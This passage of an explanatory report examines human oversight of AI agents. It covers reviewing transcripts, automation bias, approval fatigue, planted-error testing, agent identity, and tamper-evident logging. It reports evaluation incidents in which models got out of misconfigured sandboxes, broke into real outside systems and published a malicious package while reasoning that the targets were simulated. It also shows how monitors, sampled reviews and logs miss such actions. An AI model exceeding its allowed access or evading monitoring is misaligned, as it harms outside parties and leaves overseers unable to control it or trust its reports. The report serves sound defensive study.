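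The table can include only failures that somebody eventually found, which makes detection look faster than it is. A January break-in that was still undiscovered in December would have no row, even though its delay would be longer than any listed. Three of the five events also happened in July, so by early December they could not have gone unnoticed for more than about five months. A company that has never searched its transcripts doesn't appear, so Anthropic is prominent here partly because it looked and published what it found.

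### Why the transcripts were not enough

Anthropic had a transcript of the agent's January break-in for at least six months before anyone at the company knew about it.

Reading the right transcript might not have been enough either. On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what their developers intend), mainly because the models had said they believed the companies they attacked were part of a simulation. By 9 September, Anthropic had examined the same transcripts more closely and changed its mind. It now thought the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. If specialists who knew they were reading about a break-in could trust the model's account too much, a reviewer with no reason for suspicion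 would probably have done no better.

The Mythos 5 transcript shows how misleading such an account can be. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought clearly described the evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. In 72% of cases it treated what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't raise the question. A reviewer who also believed that the sandbox was closed would have found the model's reading quite natural. (The same reasoning later persuaded one of the automated monitors that Anthropic tested on the transcript.)

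There was also plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in that run. It had decided to publish the malicious package by about action 69 and began publishing it around action 1,395, so roughly 70% of the run's actions came in between. Anthropic says the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, somebody had 7 to 24 hours to read the plan and stop it. The time to harm was long enough for a review during an ordinary working day, but the time to detect was weeks or months.

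### How trust in the sandbox left nobody watching

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says, though, that this work left out evaluations, especially those in environments that outside partners had built. The company watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran only automated reviews of a sample of the transcripts after the runs had finished.

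Not watching the agent live was a sensible way to save effort as long as the sandbox worked. An agent in a sealed environment can attack only imaginary companies, so nobody needs to know immediately what it is attacking. Researchers can read the transcript later, if at all, to see how well it did. But the sandbox turned out to be open, so this reasoning no longer held, and nobody knew. Anthropic has since said that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

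Suppose, for illustration, that one sandbox in 1,000 has an opening to the internet and that a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the monitor always runs, an agent gets out unseen in one sandbox in 10,000. If the company leaves the monitor off wherever it trusts the sandbox, the figure rises to one in 1,000, though the company may still think it has two defences.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have assumed that the other had made sure the environment was closed. After the incidents, Anthropic found other sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, though none of these led to a break-in to an outside system. So it was unsafe in general to assume that a sandbox was set up as intended, though the misunderstanding with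 Irregular did the most damage.

AISI knew its agents were online because it had given them internet access. When models were less capable, it had judged that the benefit of realistic tests outweighed the risk of open access, and AISI says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. As a result, it too had nobody assigned to watch its agents while they worked. By 1 October, AISI had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls and was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

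### How much reading would have found the break-ins

Reading a random sample of transcripts sounds like a reasonable precaution. Whether it works depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose reviewers read a share *s* of all runs, chosen at random, and *k* of the runs contain a failure. Any one bad run escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of reading at least one is therefore:

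1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

In Anthropic's first search, *k* was 6 out of 141,006 runs. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only half the failures they read, which has the same effect as halving *s*.

| Share read | Transcripts read | Chance of catching at least one, if reviewers recognise every failure | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
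| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 73% |

At an hour per transcript, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to read 10% of the transcripts, and would have a slightly less than even chance of finding the failure. An hour is probably too little for a run with nearly 2,000 actions. The assumption that reviewers miss half of what they read is only illustrative, but reviewers do miss problems in what they read. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

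Catching one bad run would have given Anthropic a reason to stop and search the rest, as it did on 23 July. Without that wider search, a 10% sample would have revealed much less. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and the sample had a 34% chance of including at least one of them. It had a 10% chance of including the single run that published the package on PyPI, and about a 1 in 300 chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents.

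AISI's failures were far more common. Nine of its 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions, so someone who read ten runs at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. An organisation that runs a few dozen long tests can learn a lot by reading a handful of them soon after they finish, but with 141,006 runs it needs some way to choose which to read. In its wider search, Anthropic did this by first picking out transcripts with signs of internet access.

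Choosing which runs to read can exclude some entirely, but the formula assumes that every run has some chance of selection. Anthropic's first search left out the transcript of the January break-in, so *s* was zero for that run, and reading the other 141,006 more carefully could not have found it.

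## Can people notice problems in a system that mostly runs by itself?

If companies leave transcripts unread, they could instead have somebody watch the agent while it works. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War and found that people tend to do them badly, especially when the system is reliable. Someone whose machine fails once a year gets little practice at spotting trouble and comes to expect none.

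### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that are too hard to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

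Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may handle the controls like a beginner. His knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but somebody who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and he needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

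Bainbridge argued that people can't keep watching a system attentively for long when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but she pointed out that people can write down figures without taking any of them in.

The last step in Bainbridge's argument concerns the operator's judgement. The company installed the automatic system because it makes decisions faster or better than he does, so he can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the job in the first place, it's unclear how he is supposed to tell. She called this "an impossible task", and concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may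 require the most spending on training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. The parts about skill and attention seem to carry over well, but the "impossible task" carries over less well because checking an agent's work is often easier than doing it. A programmer who couldn't write a fast sorting routine can still test whether a list comes out sorted. But she has to think of the right test, and recent experiments suggest people often don't.

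### How attention fades

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the air force asked him in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and report each double step, which happened about two dozen times an hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

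Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double steps in the second hour. Bainbridge overstated this result by writing that it is "impossible" to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Someone watching agents may do worse than his numbers suggest, because serious failures are much rarer than two dozen an hour. In its first search of its transcripts, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects people's ability to find target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

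Mackworth's participants had too little to look at, but a person overseeing an agent usually faces what Mitchell and colleagues describe as a stream of reasoning, commands and results that arrives faster than anyone can review it. The clock experiments show that watching is hard even when the signal is simple and the watcher knows exactly what it looks like, and neither is true for someone overseeing an agent.

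### Seeing without understanding

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with automation, divides "situation awareness" into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next.

In an invented example, an engineer watches an agent that is trying to free up space on a full server. She sees it delete 40 gigabytes of files from a folder called "temp-exports", and the disk warning clears. She has perceived the action correctly, but she doesn't know that the billing system keeps each day's invoices in that folder until it sends them overnight. So she doesn't understand what the agent has deleted and can't predict that no customer will receive an invoice tomorrow. A more detailed log of the agent's commands wouldn't help her, because she already saw the deletion.

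Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how automation affects people's ability to take over when it fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. There were five levels of automation, from people deciding alone to the system deciding everything. Then the system failed and participants had to manage without it. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People who had worked under full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, probably because they had been receiving information passively instead of using it to make decisions.

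The experiment measured a delay in deciding, so it doesn't show that people could no longer do the task. But a delay alone can make oversight come too late.

### Accepting what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine proposes without checking it properly. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't point out.

The main review, published by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in 2010, covers decades of experiments. They found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people neglect to monitor automation mostly when other tasks compete for their attention. This is a problem for overseeing agents, because people use agents mainly so that they can do something else in the meantime.

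The size of the effect varies widely. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who reviewed 74 studies in 2012, estimated a more modest effect in medicine, where wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

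### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. The tendency to stop reading them is called approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

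*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader might have approved it. These figures can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because they don't include the sessions where nothing went wrong.

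Something similar may be happening to people who review agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked changes that agents proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

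Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. Their main reason is that reviewers who approved more also commented less, but this is weak evidence because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had simply improved, newcomers should have become more approving too. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

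### Three experiments with planted problems

Approval rates don't show how many approvals were mistakes. To find that out, researchers have to plant problems and measure how often people catch them.

| Study | Participants | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary ones | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python skills or better | A hidden defect in an agent's code | 39% |
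| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Seven actions that went beyond the task | 60% |

In Anthropic's experiment, testers worked on a coding task with an agent, and the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, though part of it may come from differences between people, since those who click fastest get through the most prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it let through.

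Anthropic used this result to justify replacing approval prompts with its own product. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, only a very large correction would make 13.6% a good result.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave participants code that passed the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements, after telling them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they had checked properly would have revealed little.

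Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these overreaching actions. The one they allowed most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Many people would be glad of such a call, so it's hard to count approving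 it as a failure of oversight. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

A second group in Yan's experiment saw prompts for only ten actions, chosen by an AI model, including all seven that went too far. This group allowed 46% of those seven, so cutting the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. This suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. Some participants probably considered each action and thought it was fine. A third group set its own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me each time", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came up. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

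People caught the largest share of problems in Yan's experiment, where the prompts described each action's consequences in plain language, and the smallest in Anthropic's, where testers read commands. Clearer prompts may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and participants differed too much to be sure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, as all three of these studies did.

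### Losing the skill to check

If programming skill helps people find an agent's mistakes, losing that skill would make oversight worse over time. One participant in a preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors were all experienced and still did some examinations without the tool. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

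A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have differed in other ways from the earlier patients. The doctors were also busier in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

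Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is below their rate before they had the tool. If the only change had been that doctors got worse at working without AI, their rate with it should have stayed at least as high as before. The patients or the workload probably changed as well. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the computer to point something out. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

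### What improves performance

Many researchers reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs, and that people do better with good displays, training, a sensible workload and regular tests. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

Redesigning the display has had disappointing results so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

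Changing what people do looks more promising than changing what they see. Endsley and Kiris found that people lost less situation awareness when they kept more control over decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored similar intermediate arrangements that keep the operator involved. With an agent, the user might choose between several plans instead of approving a single one. This takes longer, and a company that bought an agent to save time may not accept it.

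Some evidence supports limiting overseers' workload. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that overseers should do nothing else while they watch. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a cap on the number of prompts wouldn't have made them reliable.

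Training seems to work better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students who encountered failures of an automated aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want overseers to practise without AI and to rotate between duties.

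Planted test cases give reviewers practice and measure their performance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes "habituation testing", in which an organisation slips materially wrong proposals into a reviewer's queue and blocks them before they can take effect. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this with people who oversee agents, but some indirect evidence suggests it would help. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets afterwards. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

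The benefit may also wear off quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task where the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second sample is small, but the result suggests that an organisation would have to plant errors often.

Bainbridge objected to artificially raising the failure rate because operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection seems weaker if the organisation tells the reviewer straight after each test that the error was planted, since the reviewer then has no reason to blame the agent. Reviewers might still learn to recognise planted errors, and they would spend some time on problems that weren't real.

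### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The article does not cover most coding agents. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

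A short briefing will make people aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests it won't stop them from accepting wrong output. An overseer can override or stop a system if the provider builds the controls and the employer gives the overseer authority to use them. Spotting anomalies is the difficult requirement, and everything else depends on it. People in the three experiments with agents caught between 14% and 60% of the planted problems, even though none of them had to keep watch for months with almost nothing going wrong. So an overseer could have everything Article 14 requires and still miss many of the problems that matter.

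Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an overseer who catches a third of the serious errors is still useful. But that overseer misses the rest, so a provider shouldn't treat the overseer as a substitute for making the system safer, and somebody should measure how much the overseer catches.

Few organisations yet have to test whether their human overseers notice problems. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the technical standards for carrying out this oversight were still missing at the time. He worried that companies would work from a checklist and count overseers as well instructed once they had received two sheets of instructions. To find out whether the instructions worked, he said, a company would have to test the overseers afterwards. It could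 do this by planting errors and reporting the share that they caught.

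## What must be recorded so that people can reconstruct what a system did?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error will miss an action that nobody recorded. Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to find out what agents do. An agent identifier shows the other party that it's dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring checks behaviour as it happens and doesn't have to store anything. An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can later work out what it did.

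Suppose an agent asks a bank to make a payment. The bank could learn from an identifier that the request came from an agent, and perhaps which company runs it, but not what the agent had read before it chose the payee. The company's log could include this, but the bank can't see the log, and the money may be gone by the time an investigator opens it. Monitoring could hold the payment, but only if the monitor detects the problem before the money is sent.

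### How many agents identify themselves

The simplest identifier is a line of text in an agent's request to a website. Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an "agent card" listing safety test results, earlier incidents, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. If people report an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier to find its card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut it down.

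Google's protocol for communication between agents also has an "Agent Card", but it contains much less. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the card lists the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements. Another agent can use these details to connect, but a regulator couldn't use them to find out who gave the agent its task.

Few AI agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Developers of seven published stable details that websites could use to recognise the agents, while six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which let websites check the signature against a published key. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it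 was an AI, though some may have done so without documenting it.

Signing has since come closer to being a standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes one method. By September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had taken it up, but it was still a draft, and nobody has to use it. *FP-Agent* (2026) calls such voluntary schemes ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. That seems too harsh, since a website can at least treat signed agents differently. But a website can't tell from a missing signature whether its visitor is a person or an agent. In November, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) still described self-declaration as a courtesy that vendors offer.

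A valid signature also proves fairly little. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes bots that work for one company from agents that act for individual users. When a website recognises an agent acting for a user, it may know whose product the agent is but not who gave it the task.

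### Reconstructing one order

In a hypothetical case, a hotel manager asks a purchasing agent to replace 40 chairs for no more than €4,000. The agent creates two sub-agents, one to compare suppliers and one to place the order. The ordering agent deals with a furniture company's sales agent, which creates its own sub-agent to arrange delivery. A week later, 400 chairs arrive with an invoice for €40,000.

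To find out what happened, the two companies need seven kinds of information.

| Field | What the record might contain | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task | The manager, for 40 chairs and up to €4,000 | What did the hotel actually ask for? |
| Model and version | The ordering agent's model, which its developer updated that morning | Could the update have caused the mistake, and which other agents have it? |
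| Permissions | The ordering agent may spend up to €50,000 | Did the agent exceed its limit, or did somebody set the limit too high? |
| Each action and its result | A change from 40 chairs to 400, which the supplier's system accepted | Which agent changed the number? |
| Links between parent and child agents | The purchasing agent created the ordering agent | For whom was the ordering agent working, and which other agents should somebody stop? |
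| Synchronised times | The change came two minutes after the approval | Had the number already changed when the manager approved the order? |
| Human approval | The manager approved order 118 at 10:02 | Did a person agree to this order? |

A clock error of a few minutes can change what a person appears to have approved. Suppose the furniture company's log dates the change from 40 chairs to 400 at 09:59, and the manager approved the order at 10:02. She appears to have approved 400 chairs. But if the furniture company's clock was five minutes slow, the change happened at 10:04, after she had approved 40.

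The clocks would matter much less if the approval record included the number of chairs as well as the order number. Draft standards don't yet require this. *AI-Auth* (2026), a proposed standard for agent identity, says that audit trails must record the user or system an agent acts for. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the draft current in September also listed seven minimum fields for audit records. These include the action the agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A hotel could meet that minimum with a log that records "place order" but not that the order was for 400 chairs.

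Links between agents are the hardest field to fill in, because the chain crosses from one company to another. Each company might log its own agents perfectly and still be unable to match the hotel's ordering agent to the conversation that the furniture company's sales agent had. A shared reference number on every message would solve this. The record also needs to show whether an agent had permission to delegate, since Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises the question of whether an agent may hand work to other agents at all. If the manager never allowed sub-agents, the hotel's problem is unauthorized delegation rather than a mistyped number.

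Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 agents they studied gave users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning. Another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. The companies that make these agents may keep fuller logs internally, but a customer would have to ask for them.

### A list of running agents

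Suppose the hotel group runs 60 agents and an investigator collects logs from 57. If nobody knows there are 60, the three missing logs look the same as no activity. An inventory lists every running agent, with its owner, permissions, parent, start and stop times, and log location. The investigator can compare the inventory with the logs and ask about the missing three.

A complete list of runs would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's first search, because the number of transcripts searched wouldn't have matched the number of runs.

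Inventories are also necessary for stopping agents. If the hotel shuts down its purchasing agent, the ordering agent may keep running. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A list updated by hand can't keep up with agents that exist for a few seconds.

It is better to compile the list from a source that agents depend on, such as the system that issues their credentials or the company that sells them computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that computing providers could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of adequate identifiers and logs. Neither source is complete, because a small agent on somebody's own computer uses little computing power, and OpenAI's agents in July used credentials that nobody had issued to them.

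*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of AI agents, run by either a government or an accredited private body. It says no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent or ties its conduct to the authority of the person or company it acts for. A simulation comparing registered and unregistered agents is under way but has no quantitative results yet, so the case for such a register still rests on argument.

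### What a hash chain proves

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the events. Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions, though an administrator may be able to get around the restriction. A hash chain makes such tampering visible.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint. In a toy version with three entries from the hotel's log, the computer multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

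| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 contains 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager approves 40 chairs | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Agent orders 400 chairs | 680 | 320 |
| 3. Agent pays a deposit of €900 | 660 | 140 |

Suppose somebody at the hotel changes the 400 in the second entry to 40 after the delivery. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint will get 320 instead of the stored 680 and know that something is wrong. If the forger replaces 680 with 320, the third fingerprint no longer fits, so he has to replace that one too. The new chain is then consistent and ends in 140. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 660, can tell that he rewrote it.

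Real systems use much stronger fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Each row also has a sequence number, so a check can reveal a gap. But someone with full access to the database could rewrite the whole chain, and people could detect this only if they had stored the latest fingerprint somewhere else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if the organisation under investigation runs an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

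Once someone outside holds a hash chain's latest fingerprint, later checks can prove that nobody has changed the entries since then, but not that the entries were true or that the log includes everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the hotel's software had wrongly written 40 in the second entry from the start, the original chain would have ended in 140 and every later check would have succeeded.

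### A second record

The software that runs an agent and calls its tools usually writes the agent's record as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made aider, a coding tool of this kind, write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The researchers had given aider a hash chain, which passed its check in all 28 runs.

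Records can be misleading even without tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used program, accepts one action at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing replies for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

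Reading more carefully doesn't solve this. The researchers made one alteration to each of 115 records, mixed the altered copies with the originals, and had three people read each one. By majority vote, the readers judged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals to be altered. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues detected altered records by keeping a separate log of the messages between the program and the model, outside the program's control, and comparing it entry by entry with the program's own record. On one set of runs, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

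Zhao proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose a firm's agent sent two emails in March, both with proper approval, and logged both. If it also sent a third without approval and didn't log it, the log would be identical, so nobody who reads only the log can know whether the agent sent the third email. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would be valid either way.

His main example, invented for teaching, is a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, a person must grant permission before the agent sends an email with an attachment. The agent logs what it sends, an authorisation server logs the permissions people grant, and a mail gateway logs everything that leaves the firm. For one email, the recipient and attachment match in all three logs. For another, the only record of approval is a confirmation in the agent's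 own chat window. The authorisation server has no matching permission, so if its log is complete, this email alone shows that the firm broke its policy.

The server's log for the hour around a third email is missing because the firm lost it when moving its storage. Zhao thinks it would be a mistake to call this email a violation, since the lost log may have shown a person granting permission. In the last case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record reveals that an email is missing from the agent's log, but the firm would need more information to explain why.

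The gateway can do this only because every external email must pass through it. An action that bypasses every recorded route would leave no entry in either log. People still need at least one record from a source independent of the system it describes, because some agents altered records of their own actions in 2026.

### What EU law requires

From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

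Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention model versions, permissions or links between agents. Zhao criticises it for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards could supply these details, and by September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft.

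Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems (European Commission). If an agent works across several companies, each must keep the logs it controls, but neither article requires anyone to combine them.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs, because Anthropic took longer than that to discover its January break-in. The Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't have covered that evaluation, but a company that deleted its logs after six months, the legal minimum, would no longer have had any record of the break-in to find. The articles call for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which can be longer, and other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the minimum.

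Amendments in a text from the Council of the EU (2026) allow the European Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 12 and 19 for high-risk systems in certain regulated products if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection.

### Privacy, worker surveillance, cost and power

A detailed log of an agent's actions can easily reveal a lot about its user. If the agent handles her email and calendar, the log may include her medical appointments and her arguments with her landlord. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could use such information for surveillance. They propose collecting less data where the risk is low and limiting who can see it. Most people with access would get only totals or records without names. An investigator who needed to identify someone would have to show a compelling reason, and an independent third party might have to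 approve the request.

Engineers can also design the log to reveal less. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry by default and can disclose them one at a time. *aiAuthZ* makes the contents of old entries unrecoverable but keeps their fingerprints, so people can still check the chain. This protects privacy but leaves investigators with less information. A year later, they could prove that the hotel manager had approved an order but might no longer be able to read how many chairs it was for.

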